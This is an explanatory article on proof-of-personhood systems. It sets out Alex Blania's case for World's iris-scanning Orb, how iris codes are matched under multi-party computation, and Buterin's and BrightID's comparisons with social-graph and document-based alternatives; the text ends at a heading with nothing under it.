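# Alex Blania's case for iris scans as proof of personhood

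## How a system can check that each account belongs to a different person

Proof of personhood is a check that a human controls an online account and holds no other account in the same system, ideally without revealing who that human is. Alex Blania, one of its best-known advocates, runs Tools for Humanity, the company that builds the Orb, a camera that photographs people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded World (formerly Worldcoin), the project around the Orb. World now calls the check "proof of human", a term Blania used in a podcast interview, Bankless' *Can Worldcoin Fix The Internet's 99% Bot Problem?* (2025). WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, a copy of the project's earlier whitepaper, uses the older term, shortened to "PoP".

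The check is meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person or program poses as many people by opening many accounts. If a project pays every registered human ten dollars a month, someone who registers 500 times collects 5,000 dollars a month. Someone who opens enough accounts can also decide an online vote.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, writes in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023) that a working system has a list of public keys, each belonging to a different human. (A public key is the half of a cryptographic key pair that its owner can show to anyone. The owner uses the other half, the secret private key, to prove that the public key is theirs.) A person can put only one key on the list, and a bot can't put any.

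People often confuse three questions: whether a human is present, whether that human has already enrolled, and whether the person who enrolled still controls the account. A CAPTCHA, the distorted-text or picture puzzle on many websites, tests only whether a human is present. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that one person can solve such puzzles repeatedly and open an account each time. Unlocking a phone with a face tests only whether the same person still has control. The phone makes a one-to-one comparison between the face in front of it and the owner's stored record, which can't show whether the owner has a second phone. To find out whether someone has already enrolled, a system needs a one-to-many comparison of the newcomer with everyone who enrolled before, which takes more work with each new member.

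A system can answer one of these three questions correctly and another incorrectly. If a person enrols honestly and then sells the private key, a real and unique human did enrol, but a stranger now has the account. All three questions are also separate from the question of who someone is. Biometric Update's *World ID changing the world or sci fi dystopia* says that World ID, the credential that World issues, is meant to show that the holder is human and unique without showing who they are.

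### Documents, acquaintances and puzzles

The most familiar method relies on identity documents issued by a state. A user photographs a passport or identity card, usually along with a selfie, and a company compares the two. Most modern passports also have a chip that holds the owner's name, date of birth, document number and photograph, and the issuing state signs this data with its private key. A phone held against the passport can read the chip, and an app can then check the signature with the state's public key. If a forger changes even one letter of the data, the signature is no longer valid. This check shows only that the document is genuine. To catch a second account, the service must also store something derived from the document, such as a scrambled form of its number, and reject anyone who presents the same document again. Users can prove that they have a validly signed passport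 without revealing their names by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. World accepts documents as a lesser level of check. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), companies that use World can choose between a selfie, a government ID and the Orb.

BrightID uses social-graph verification instead of documents, so people whom the system already accepts vouch for newcomers. A new user joins a video call, which BrightID calls a verification party, where the participants verify one another. To reach a higher level, named Bitu, the user needs vouches from enough people who already have it. In such webs of trust, Siddarth and colleagues explain, an attacker can invent any number of accounts that vouch for each other, but will struggle to get many real members to vouch for them. The fake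 accounts can be detected because they form a cluster with few links to the rest of the graph.

Gitcoin Passport combines many weak signs that an account belongs to a distinct person. Gitcoin is a crowdfunding platform for open-source software that distributes matching money by quadratic funding, a formula that favours projects with many separate donors. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. One donation of 100 dollars counts as 100, while a hundred donations of one dollar count as 10,000, so a donor who splits one gift across a hundred fake accounts multiplies its weight a hundredfold. To make this harder, Passport lets users collect "stamps", which are credentials from elsewhere, such as an account at a large website, a history of blockchain transactions, or a verification from BrightID or Proof of Humanity. The stamps' weights add up to a score,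 and each application sets its own minimum score. The Holonym Foundation acquired Passport in 2025 and renamed it Human Passport.

In Proof of Humanity, an applicant publishes a video of themselves and puts down a deposit, and an existing member vouches for them. Anyone can then challenge the entry during a waiting period. Kleros, an online court, settles the dispute, and if the video isn't genuine, the applicant loses the deposit and the challenger gets a reward. In the 2020 design that Siddarth and colleagues describe, a member who vouches for a fake or duplicate applicant also loses a deposit and their place on the register.

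Idena makes all its members take a test at the same moment, because nobody can take two tests at once. Each puzzle shows the same pictures in two different orders, only one of which makes a sensible story. Members also write the puzzles for later tests, and newcomers need an invitation from a member. In 2020, the tests took place about every two weeks. People solved around 95% of the puzzles that year, and AI teams had reached 60–76%.

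Circles users vouch for each other, and each user judges a stranger by the chain of trust that leads from that user to the stranger. Circles keeps no common list, so two users can reach different answers about the same person.

### One person at the Orb

A new user, Ines, installs an app that generates a key pair on her phone, then goes to a place that has an Orb. Blania estimates that she stands in front of it for about 20 seconds. Its sensors and image classifiers check for signs of a live human rather than a photograph or model, and it photographs her face and both irises. In the 2023 version that Buterin describes, she also holds up a QR code containing her public key, which ties the scan to her phone.

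The Orb then turns each iris picture into an iris code. It applies filters that respond to the texture at many points of the iris, and records the responses as a string of bits. The fullest public account of what happens next is *Large-Scale MPC*, by Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues (2024). Some of them worked for the Worldcoin Foundation, the project's non-profit arm, and the rest for companies that built the system with it. According to the paper, a code is 12,800 bits long. Each code comes with a mask, a second string that marks the positions where an eyelash or something similar hid the iris, so that the comparison can skip them.

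The system compares two codes by the fraction of bits that differ, counting only the positions usable in both. It can't simply search the database for an identical code, because no two pictures of the same eye give exactly the same one. The fraction is small for two pictures of one eye and close to one half for two different eyes, because unrelated bits match about half the time. If it falls below a fixed threshold, the system treats the two codes as coming from the same eye. Because people tilt their heads, the system repeats the comparison with the new code rotated to 31 slightly different angles, and does this for both eyes. Each newcomer therefore requires 62 passes through the database, or 620 million comparisons if the database holds ten million codes.

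A single server could do all this, but its operator would then hold everybody's iris code. World instead uses multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from data split among them, without any of them seeing all of it. In the paper's baseline scheme, the Orb splits each number in the code into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, in arithmetic that wraps round to zero at 65,536. To hide a 1, for instance, the Orb might draw 40,000 and 12,000 at random and then pick 13,537, because the three add up to 65,537, which wraps round to 1. Each of three parties gets two of the three numbers and can learn nothing about the original number without the third.

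The parties can still measure the difference between two codes that none of them can read. Each bit is written as +1 or −1, and each masked position as 0. Multiplying two codes position by position and adding the results counts +1 for every agreement, −1 for every disagreement and 0 for every masked position. If *n* positions are usable and *d* of them differ, the total is *n* − 2*d*. With 10,000 usable positions and 2,500 differences, the total is 5,000, while for unrelated eyes it stays close to zero. So *d*/*n* is below a threshold *t* exactly when the total is above (1 − 2*t*)*n*. The parties can do this multiplication and addition on their pieces with very little traffic between them. Bloemen and colleagues estimate that this cuts the traffic for one pass through a million codes from roughly 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. With eight high-end graphics processors per party, their version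 made 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Ines's 620 million would take about a seventh of a second at that rate.

At the end, the parties merge all the separate results into one yes or no, without having to learn which stored code produced a match. Ajay Patel, the head of World ID at Tools for Humanity, sums up the query as "have you seen this code before?" in Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots*. The codes stay secret only if at least two of the three parties are honest, because any two could pool their numbers and rebuild them. The paper also assumes that every party runs the protocol as written, even if one of them tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. According to the paper, the protocols could be adapted to parties that cheat outright.

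If the answer is no, the pieces of Ines's codes are added to the database and her public key is added to the list of verified humans. Some weeks later she wants to vote in a poll on a website. Her phone generates a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the private key for some public key on the list, without revealing which one. This proof alone would let her vote a hundred times, since a hundred anonymous proofs could come from a hundred people. Her phone therefore attaches a nullifier, which World ID's code documentation, *world_id_primitives*, defines as a one-time identifier derived from the user, the website and the action. A second vote in the same poll produces the same nullifier, so the website rejects it. On another website she gets a different nullifier, so the two sites can't use it to tell that they have the same visitor.

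All this shows that the vote comes from a World ID that has not voted yet, but not that Ines is the one holding the phone. Worldcoin's technical proposal for subsidising transaction fees describes a separate "session proof" in the current protocol, which lets a website check that a returning visitor is using the same World ID as before. Someone who had taken over her phone and its keys could produce that proof too. To check that the person is Ines, World uses her face. The Orb signs the picture it took of her and sends it to her phone, and Blania describes an app that compares this picture with the live image in a Zoom call or with a profile photograph on Tinder. Both are one-to-one comparisons and don't need the iris database.

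### What is stored, and what changed after 2023

When Buterin wrote in July 2023, the iris codes were in one database on a central server. The project planned to replace the database with a decentralised system once it was sure the codes worked. The server held codes and no images, but Bloemen and colleagues list several dangers of a central database: thieves have one obvious target, a leak does more harm if someone links the codes to other records, and whoever runs the database could use it to discriminate against particular ethnic groups.

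In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had moved its iris codes into a multi-party system and securely deleted the old system, including the codes stored there. The first version of the new system split the data between two computers. The second split it differently, among three, according to *World* (2024) by Least Authority, the security firm that audited both versions.

Splitting data protects it only as far as the parties holding the pieces are independent, and World changed those parties in 2025. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that the operators are now the blockchain engineering company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a research centre at UC Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation (the Worldcoin Foundation's new name)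 runs any of the computers. The Orb encrypts each party's pieces and sends them separately, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025), so no party should receive a complete iris code.

World says the Orb encrypts the pictures, sends them to the user's phone and then permanently deletes its own copy. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes this as a vendor's claim. If so, Ines would have the only copy of her pictures.

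Her private key is also on the phone, and until recently that tied her World ID to one device. World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced the single key with an account that can have several keys, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. She can use it on a phone and a tablet, replace an old key, and recover the account if she loses a device. The public part of the record is on World Chain, the project's own blockchain. Worldcoin's *world-id-protocol* lists the contracts now in use there.

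## Blania's argument for scanning irises

Blania argues by elimination. He gives a reason why each of the other ways of telling people apart would fail worldwide, which leaves him with the iris and a purpose-built camera. He made this case in April 2026 in *Alex Blania on Proof of Human and Building World's Identity Network*, an episode of The a16z Show, the podcast of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm is an investor in his company, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz was one of the two interviewers. Horowitz mostly agreed with Blania, whose pitch he recalled hearing about six years earlier.

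Blania wants a system in which each person has one account, or a limited number, and keeps ownership, ideally without giving up anonymity. World's white paper lists more requirements. The system must tell billions of people apart, keep out duplicates, and issue a credential that is hard to sell or steal. The white paper also requires decentralisation and privacy, which it bases on the project's values rather than on what is needed to prove personhood. Some of Blania's arguments for ruling out alternatives work only for people who share those values.

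### Online records and vouching

Blania recalls that when the company started, many people wanted to use an account's history to judge whether its owner was human. They thought someone who had owned several accounts for years and regularly posted or contributed code was probably human, and that people who knew each other offline could vouch for each other. Blania's team dismissed this approach almost immediately because they assumed that AI would eventually be able to do anything purely digital. An AI could build up a record on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and attest that five other AIs were human.

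Blania discusses this "web of trust" as a category without naming any projects. The white paper names some. It objects that members of systems like Proof of Humanity make mistakes, that deposits discourage them from vouching, and that not everyone can afford to lock up money. It groups BrightID with methods that analyse social graphs, and objects that the necessary relationships form slowly. It also predicts that AI, perhaps with human help, will build convincing profiles in large numbers. Neither the interview nor this chapter of the white paper mentions Gitcoin Passport, though the same argument could clearly be made against its stamps for long-standing accounts.

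This step is a forecast about AI, and it is more convincing for online records than for vouching. Blania told Bankless about a University of Zurich experiment in which an AI posted in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI tailored its replies to each person's posting history and was good at changing opinions. So an AI can pass as a persuasive forum member. That doesn't show it could get vouches from people who insist on meeting in person, and vouches from other AIs are a poor substitute, a point Buterin takes further.

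### Government IDs

Blania's main objection to government IDs is political. He thinks free speech is safer if states don't control the system used to decide who counts as a person online. This is a value judgement, and someone who trusts their government more than a start-up could conclude the opposite.

He also says that coverage is uneven. Singapore may have excellent digital identity, but that is little help to Meta, which has 3 billion users around the world. According to the white paper, which cites McKinsey, more than half of the world's population has no ID that a service can verify digitally, and documents with readable chips are rarer still. Coverage will improve if more states issue such documents.

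The white paper makes a stronger technical objection, which is that one person can hold several unique documents. A renewed passport usually has a new number, and someone may have a passport and a driving licence, or passports from two countries. To link these documents to one person, a service would have to match names, addresses and other details that change or that many people share, and it would make many mistakes. Cryptography can prove that each document is genuine, but not that two documents belong to different people.

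The objection about anonymity is weaker. Horowitz said people would lose it instantly, while Blania said only that a system that preserved it would be very hard to build. By then, World had built something close to one. In December 2024 it began a pilot in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea that let people add a chip passport to their World ID. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* quotes the company as saying that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation receives the passport data. Blania told Bankless that chip passports were the most promising alternative to the Orb, because a service could use the state's signature on each one to spot repeat sign-ups. But he thought they were much less private than the Orb, even with zero-knowledge proofs. One possible reason is that the issuing state has its own copy of the signed data and might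 be able to work out which of its citizens had enrolled. World processes the passports with multi-party computation, which should make that harder.

### The arithmetic of one-to-many comparison

The remaining option is biometrics, and the argument for it is mostly arithmetic. A biometric system can make two kinds of mistake. In a false match, it mistakes an honest newcomer for someone already enrolled and turns them away. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone who has already enrolled and gives them a second account.

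Suppose one comparison in a million gives a false match. This is good enough to unlock a phone, because a stranger who picks it up is compared only with the owner. A newcomer to a network of 10 million people is compared with all of them and can expect ten false matches. The chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, so the network is in effect closed to new members. In general, if *p* is the false match rate and *N* the number of people enrolled, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *pN* when *pN* is small. The expected number of false matches per newcomer grows only in proportion to the network, although Blania calls this "an exponential problem".

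Irises can cope with this because they vary so much. John Daugman, a computer scientist at Cambridge, devised the iris code, and his own codes have 2,048 bits. Neighbouring bits tend to agree, so a code has only about 245 bits of entropy, making it as unpredictable as 245 tosses of a fair coin. In *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* (2023), Daugman likens comparing two different eyes to making those tosses and counting the heads as disagreements. Fewer than one run in a billion gives less than 30% heads. A system can therefore accept two pictures as the same eye even if a bad photograph makes almost 30% of the bits differ, and still hardly ever confuse two people.

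Daugman gets the number of tosses from the spread of the results. In *n* tosses of a fair coin, the fraction of heads has a standard deviation of √(0.25/*n*). In a database of West African irises, the standard deviation was 0.0331, which gives *n* = 228.

Others have tested this theory's predictions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made 1.2 trillion comparisons between 3.9 million iris images and 315,000 from a distant and separate population. Daugman had predicted one false match in 1.1 billion if the system accepts up to 30% disagreement, and NIST measured one in 2 billion. At 28%, he had predicted one in 92 billion, and NIST measured one in 40 billion. This is the firmest part of Blania's case, and it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

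Daugman's web page *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* puts the odds of a false match in a single comparison at one in 13 billion, at a threshold of 29%. At that rate, a person joining a network of 10 million has about a 0.08% chance of a false match. At a billion users the chance is about 7%, and the system would have turned away more than 37 million people by then. Daugman proposes tightening the threshold as the database grows, since each percentage point cuts false matches almost tenfold. He warns that the "1 in a million" often cited for irises already includes this adjustment, so multiplying it by the size of the database is a mistake. At 28%, a person joining a network of a billion has about a 1% chance of a false match on his prediction and 2.5% on NIST's measurement.

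Using both eyes helps far more. A person's two irises differ from each other almost as much as two strangers' irises do, so the false match rates for the two eyes can be multiplied. If both eyes must match at 29%, Daugman puts the false match rate at about 1 in 10²⁰. He then applies a very strict standard, based on the puzzle about shared birthdays. He calculates how many people a database can hold before a false match between any two of them becomes more likely than not. That number is about √(1.386/*p*), where *p* is the false match rate. It comes to about 12 billion people for both eyes and 370,000 for one eye at 28%.

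These numbers vary by ethnic group. Daugman reports that irises of people of Sub-Saharan African descent tend to have a coarser texture, and that entropy ranges from about 225 to 265 bits across groups. With one eye and a threshold of 28%, a collision becomes likely at 134,000 people for the lowest entropy and at about a million for the highest. A single threshold would therefore turn away more newcomers from some groups than from others, though with two eyes it should turn away very few from any group.

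### What stricter matching costs

Requiring both eyes to match before the system recognises someone makes it easier to enrol twice, because one bad picture is enough to get a returning person through. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, the white paper's chapter on error rates, compares this rule with one that requires only one eye to match. It uses three sets of error rates for a single eye: a cautious early guess at how iris recognition would perform outdoors, a result that Daugman published, and the performance of an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC in NIST's tests. The last two columns below follow from those rates if errors in the two eyes are independent.

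| System | False match rate, one eye | False non-match rate, one eye | Newcomers wrongly refused at 1 billion users, both eyes | Repeat enrolments missed, both eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's early estimate | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Daugman's system | 1 in 9 million | 0.014% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| NEC's algorithm | 1 in 100 million | 4.5% | 0.00001% | 8.8% |

If a match on either eye is enough, the system catches nearly all repeat enrolments but soon becomes unusable. At 10 million users, it would wrongly refuse 18% of newcomers with NEC's error rates and 89% with Daugman's. The white paper concludes that a network of billions has to require both eyes. It says the company's own algorithm performed about as well as Daugman's system, even in uncontrolled surroundings. Elsewhere it gives the company's own figure of one false match in 40 trillion for irises, and the company's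 estimate that a network of 8 billion would therefore wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 5,000.

The share of repeat enrolments that the system misses doesn't grow with the network, because only one earlier record can match. But these rates describe ordinary users, and someone who wants a second account can squint at the camera or come back and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, about 70 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success.

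Newer software may miss fewer enrolled people. NIST's *IREX 10* is a continuing test of one-to-many iris search, and in May 2026 NIST published results for one algorithm with 500,000 people enrolled. Using both eyes, the algorithm missed 0.5% of enrolled people at a setting where 1% of searches for people who weren't enrolled gave a false match. At a stricter setting, where 0.1% of those searches gave a false match, it missed 0.6%. Using two eyes gave fewer misses than using one, the opposite of what the table would suggest, presumably because the software combines the evidence from both.

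With one eye, the same tightening cut this algorithm's false matches by a factor of ten but raised its misses from 1.2% to 11.3%. Daugman had written that a system could cut false matches by a factor of at least 10,000 without doubling its misses.

### Whether faces hit a wall

Blania says that faces and fingerprints contain too little information, and that a network relying on them could not keep growing "after tens of millions of users". Daugman is more critical of faces, taking one false match in 1,000 as a good benchmark across a wide range of image quality. At that rate, a group of 38 people probably includes two whom the software confuses.

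Current results for good photographs are far better than that. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), NEC's face algorithm missed 0.15% of enrolled people when set so that 0.1% of searches for people who were not enrolled gave a false match. This is much stricter than allowing one false match per 1,000 comparisons, which would produce a false match in nearly every search of a large database.

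The error rate this implies for a bigger network depends on how many faces each search covered. Assuming errors grow in proportion to the database, if each search covered 1 million faces, a network of 50 million would wrongly refuse about 5% of newcomers, and a network of a billion would refuse 63%. If each covered 12 million, the figures are 0.4% and 8%. In the 12 million case, face recognition at a billion users does about as well as a single iris at Daugman's 29% threshold. The white paper also makes a milder claim than Blania, predicting that face recognition would, under the best conditions, refuse over 10% of legitimate newcomers in a network of billions.

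So the results don't settle whether face recognition breaks down at tens of millions of people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used photographs of 12.3 million people, and the largest database in the results that IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced this August was still about 12 million. The 2018 photographs were mostly well-controlled portraits, and selfies taken in bad light would give worse results. Identical twins are a problem in a database of any size. About 1% of people have an identical twin, Daugman writes, and face software can't tell the two apart, but their iris codes differ as much as those of strangers.

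NEC's face algorithm missed fewer people than the 2026 iris algorithm at the same rate of false alarms. The tests used different people and different pictures, so the results don't show which method is more accurate. But the case for irises depends on systems with hundreds of millions of users or more, where false matches between faces would accumulate.

The white paper's case against fingerprints relies less on numbers. Ridges wear down, and people can alter them with cuts. If a system used all ten fingers, cheats could combine prints from several people. DNA would be accurate enough, but it is expensive to read and reveals much else about a person.

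### Why the iris needs its own camera

The case for the Orb is separate from the case for measuring irises, because phones already have cameras and companies sell iris scanners. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, either would have been much easier to use, but neither can withstand determined cheating when nobody supervises the scan and people have money to gain. Biometric Update reports that, according to the white paper, phone cameras also capture too little detail across the iris.

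Blania's main worry about phones is fake video. A cheat can hold a screen up to the lens or feed a deepfake directly into the phone's camera stream. The service receives a moving, blinking face and can't reliably verify its source. The Orb's live-person checks use several wavelengths of light, and its maker controls the hardware between the lens and the software.

The injection attack is real, but how far it disqualifies phones depends partly on how well detectors will keep up with forgers. Tools for Humanity argued against selfies in an article that barely discussed liveness detection, the software that checks for a real person in front of the camera. Its evidence included a link to coverage of a May 2022 report by the security firm Sensity, which found most of ten leading identity-checking products "severely vulnerable" to deepfakes. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin developer argues against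 selfie biometrics as effective proof of humanity* criticises the article and replies that not all vendors included liveness detection by default at the time.

The Orb system still relies on phones for later face checks against the Orb's signed picture, which exposes those checks to the same fake video. Blania trusts recent iPhones with the task to a meaningful degree, but not old Android phones, whose owners he says might have to return to an Orb a couple of times a year. He has said that it would take about 50,000 Orbs to put one within 15 minutes of people across the United States.

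### The exceptions Blania allows

Although Blania argues for the iris by eliminating the alternatives, he told Bankless that palm veins "could work" for one-to-many comparison, and that other companies were raising money for devices that scan palms or faces. He said his team were not "Orb maxis" and would build anything they believed would work as proof of human. He still considered the Orb, or something much like it, the only way to reach everyone as AI improves. If palm veins do work, his argument supports a dedicated device more strongly than it supports the iris.

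World also offers weaker checks than the iris scan. On The a16z Show, Blania said that platforms could accept its passport credential but that hardly any had chosen to, which he attributed to the stigma of government ID. He also described Face Check, which takes a picture with the phone's camera and uses multi-party computation to check whether the person has enrolled before. It is much less accurate than the Orb, but he estimated that it might limit someone who could otherwise open a hundred accounts to 10 or 20. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that Selfie Check, the current selfie service, provides the lowest of World's three levels of assurance.

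Blania calls Face Check a temporary solution that can help World grow, and expects deepfakes to break it. Until then, it may be enough for a website that mainly wants to stop one person from running thousands of accounts, but not for a vote or a payment to every human, where even a second account is fraud. The number of platforms that need the Orb depends on how strict a limit they want and how soon Blania's forecast comes true.

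## Buterin's assessment of the Orb and its rivals

Blania argues for the Orb by ruling out everything else. Vitalik Buterin reviewed most of the same alternatives in July 2023, found that each had strengths the others lacked, and proposed combining them. Fortune (2023) summarized his view of World as a worthy attempt at a very difficult problem. That summary is fair, but Buterin also expected vouching to take over more of the Orb's function in the long run.

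### Four risks, and whose fault they are

Buterin names four risks for World. The first is privacy, since a registry of iris codes may reveal something about the people in it. The second is accessibility. There were only a few hundred Orbs at the time, and he thought it would be hard ever to put one within five kilometres of everyone. The third is centralization, because outsiders can't verify that an Orb has no backdoor. The fourth is security, which covers hacked phones, people threatened into enrolling with somebody else's key, and 3D-printed "fake people" good enough to pass the scan.

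Buterin distinguishes faults that come from World's own choices from those shared by all biometric systems and those shared by any proof of personhood. Fake people made with 3D printing threaten only biometric systems, while phone theft and the sale of accounts threaten BrightID as much as World. Proof of Humanity, BrightID and Circles need no special hardware, so they don't face the risk of a dishonestly built Orb. A fault is a reason to prefer a rival only if the rival lacks it, so most of Buterin's case against the Orb concerns who makes it.

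Buterin was less worried about privacy. Anyone who scans a person's eye, by force or in secret, could compute the iris code and look it up to learn whether that person had joined. But a system that blocks repeat sign-ups must be able to make that check. The codes might also reveal sex, ethnicity or some medical conditions, though far less than street cameras already do. On balance, he judged the privacy of stored codes "sufficient".

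For people who wanted more privacy, Buterin described two improvements. If two scans of the same eye reliably differed in under 10% of their bits, the system could replace the full code with a string of error-correction data at most a fifth as long. Alternatively, it could put the codes into multi-party computation, which World did the following year, though Buterin cautioned that somebody would have to govern the set of parties.

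### Why one bad Orb maker is enough

The database accepts a new iris code because an Orb has signed it, and that signature is its only evidence that there was an eye in front of the camera. Someone who controls a valid signing key can therefore make up a string of bits and sign it. A random string differs from every stored code in about half its positions, just as a real newcomer's code does, so the search finds no match and the system issues a World ID each time. Buterin concludes that a single malicious or hacked manufacturer could create unlimited fake people. Daugman's error rates don't cover this attack, because they apply to codes from real eyes.

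Tools for Humanity was the only company making Orbs in 2023, and the plan was to let other organisations build them under the supervision of a collective governing body. More makers would reduce dependence on one company but would also mean more signing keys, any one of which could be used to corrupt the list.

World's team was proposing regular audits of Orbs, which Buterin compared to international nuclear inspections. He thought even imperfect audits could greatly reduce the number of fake Orbs. He also wanted each World ID to record which manufacturer, and ideally which Orb, had issued it. The record could stay private on the user's phone as long as the user could prove it on demand. If an Orb turned out to be bad, services could then reject every ID it had issued, including old ones. Honest people who had enrolled at that Orb would also lose their IDs and would need another Orb nearby.

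### Selling, renting and coercion

A real person can enrol at an uncompromised Orb while holding up a stranger's QR code, in exchange for money. Buterin thought this was already happening, and that neither World nor Proof of Humanity was seeing many deepfakes because hiring low-paid workers to sign up was cheaper. His remedy is to let people re-register, which cancels their previous ID. Buyers then can't trust sellers, who may return to an Orb the next day and cancel the ID they sold. A regular payment to every ID holder gives sellers a reason to do so. The remedy works only where people know they can re-register and have an Orb within reach.

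Being able to cancel an ID does not prevent renting, because someone who lends out an ID for one vote has no need to cancel it later. Some voting systems let a voter secretly replace an earlier vote, so a briber can't be sure the vote they paid for will count, but this fails if the briber has held the key since registration. Buterin suggests running whole applications inside multi-party computation, so that users can't prove to anyone what they did, or having four randomly chosen local people take part in each registration.

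Governments are harder to stop. A government could hide Orbs in passport-control booths and register everyone who passes through, using keys it controls. It could also ban independent Orbs so that nobody can re-register. Buterin doesn't think World could prevent this outright. Requiring people to speak a set phrase when they enrol would at least make hidden scanning difficult, and services could then reject IDs from the Orbs involved.

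### Three approaches on four criteria

Buterin sums up his comparison in a chart, where "general hardware" means phones and ordinary cameras, like those used for Proof of Humanity's videos, and "specialized hardware" means devices like the Orb.

| Approach | Privacy | Ease of access and growth | Decentralization | Keeping out fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
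| Biometrics, general hardware | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics, specialized hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

Much of Buterin's assessment agrees with Blania's. Buterin expected phone-based biometrics to remain viable for only another one or two years, and he rates the Orb best on privacy. Their clearest disagreement, shown in the last column, is over vouching. Blania dismissed it because AIs would learn to do it, while Buterin ranks it above the Orb at keeping out fake people. They also disagree on decentralization, which World's white paper lists as a requirement and on which Buterin gives the Orb its lowest mark.

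The last column covers only resistance to fake people. Proof of personhood must also stop a real person from holding several accounts, and Buterin thinks biometrics do this better. He concedes that a rich, well-connected person could use those connections to collect many vouched identities but could get only one biometric ID.

### How a graph limits fake accounts

In Blania's example, an AI vouches for five other AIs. Graph methods give such vouches almost no value, because their results depend on the number of links between fake accounts and real people, which researchers call attack edges.

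SybilRank, an algorithm that BrightID has used, is one example. As Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, it starts by giving a fixed amount of trust to a few accounts that humans have checked, called seeds. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. Trust spreads quickly among real people, who have many links to each other, but it can reach the fakes only across the attack edges. The algorithm stops early, after a number of rounds proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts. It then divides each account's trust by its number of links and ranks the results. In a toy network of five real accounts and four fakes, every real account outranked every fake after four rounds, but after more than 50 rounds the trust had evened out and the ranking was useless.

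In a network of *n* people with *g* attack edges (links from real users to fakes), the number of fakes that outrank real users is at most on the order of *g* log *n*. If the formula's constant were 1 and the logarithm natural, each mistaken vouch would let in about 14 fakes in a network of a million people and 21 in a network of a billion. An attacker who creates a million more AIs gains nothing without more links to humans, whereas a single corrupt Orb maker faces no such limit.

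The result depends on the assumptions that attack edges are few and that the attacker places them at random. An attacker who befriends people close to the seeds does better. Cao and colleagues also simulated 5,000 fake accounts attached to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges, a random real account had only a 70% chance of outranking a random fake, compared with 50% for guessing.

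The 2013 survey *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* gives a similar condition for an older method called SybilLimit, whose guarantee holds only while *g* stays small compared with *n*/log *n*. For a million users, *n*/log *n* is about 72,000 links. Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues (2015), in *Íntegro*, report that attackers could connect their fakes to 1,000 social-network users for 26 dollars or less. At that price, 72,000 links cost under 1,900 dollars. Those links were friend requests that careless strangers accepted. A vouch from someone who insists on meeting the applicant would surely cost more, but how well the limit protects still depends on the price of a link.

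Results from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, show that SybilRank is less accurate at finding fake accounts when they befriend real users. In its first trial there, nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake. When Boshmaf and colleagues later ran it on the same network, only 43% of the lowest-ranked 20,000 were. Their own system, which predicts which real users are likely to accept strangers and gives those users' links less weight, reached 95%.

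Participants who sell control of their accounts pose a different problem from careless ones. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) describe "puppeteers" on Idena who paid verified people for control of their accounts. Each account has a real person behind it and may have genuine links, so an algorithm that looks for fake accounts will not detect it.

### The case for vouching, and BrightID's reply

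Buterin also largely agreed with the other arguments for social graphs. The graphs need no new devices or biometric data, and they avoid a permanent race between the Orb's designers and people who build better fakes. Someone who keeps two separate identities could get both verified. A graph can also produce a score, so a mistake lowers someone's standing, while a failed iris scan might shut them out completely.

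In a social-graph system, however, a newcomer has to know an existing member, which could exclude whole regions. The graph also exposes who knows whom, and cryptography hides that less well than it hides an iris code. Most people also won't bother to report who is real. Buterin feared that systems would come to rely on shortcuts such as passports, until the "social graph" was just a record of which states recognise which citizens.

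BrightID replied soon after the essay appeared, answering the last objection with a new method called Aura. In Aura, volunteers called players do most of the vouching for ordinary users, and other volunteers, called managers, watch for suspicious regions of the graph and cut them off. If one user in a hundred became a player and one player in a hundred became a manager, a network of 10 billion people would need to run SybilRank only on a graph of about a million managers. At the time, Aura had been released only as an early test, and its designers were making major changes.

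*Fighting small-scale sybil attacks with known identifiers*, a post on BrightID's forum, describes a way to catch a person who gets verified twice through different friends. Players would compare the phone numbers, email addresses and Twitter accounts they already know, scrambling them first. They could check these details in pairs or triples so that an attacker who knew only someone's Twitter name couldn't block that person.

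The strongest part of BrightID's reply was its criticism of re-registration. If the newest registration always wins, a thief who copies someone's irises with a fake Orb and can get the copy past a real one can cancel the victim's account again and again. Otherwise, somebody has to decide who the rightful owner is, and BrightID asked whether World would need an "iris court". A BrightID user who loses an account can ask the people who know them to restore it. BrightID admitted that finding the first members was its main challenge, and that anyone who seized a user's phone could see their connections.

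### Starting a graph from iris scans

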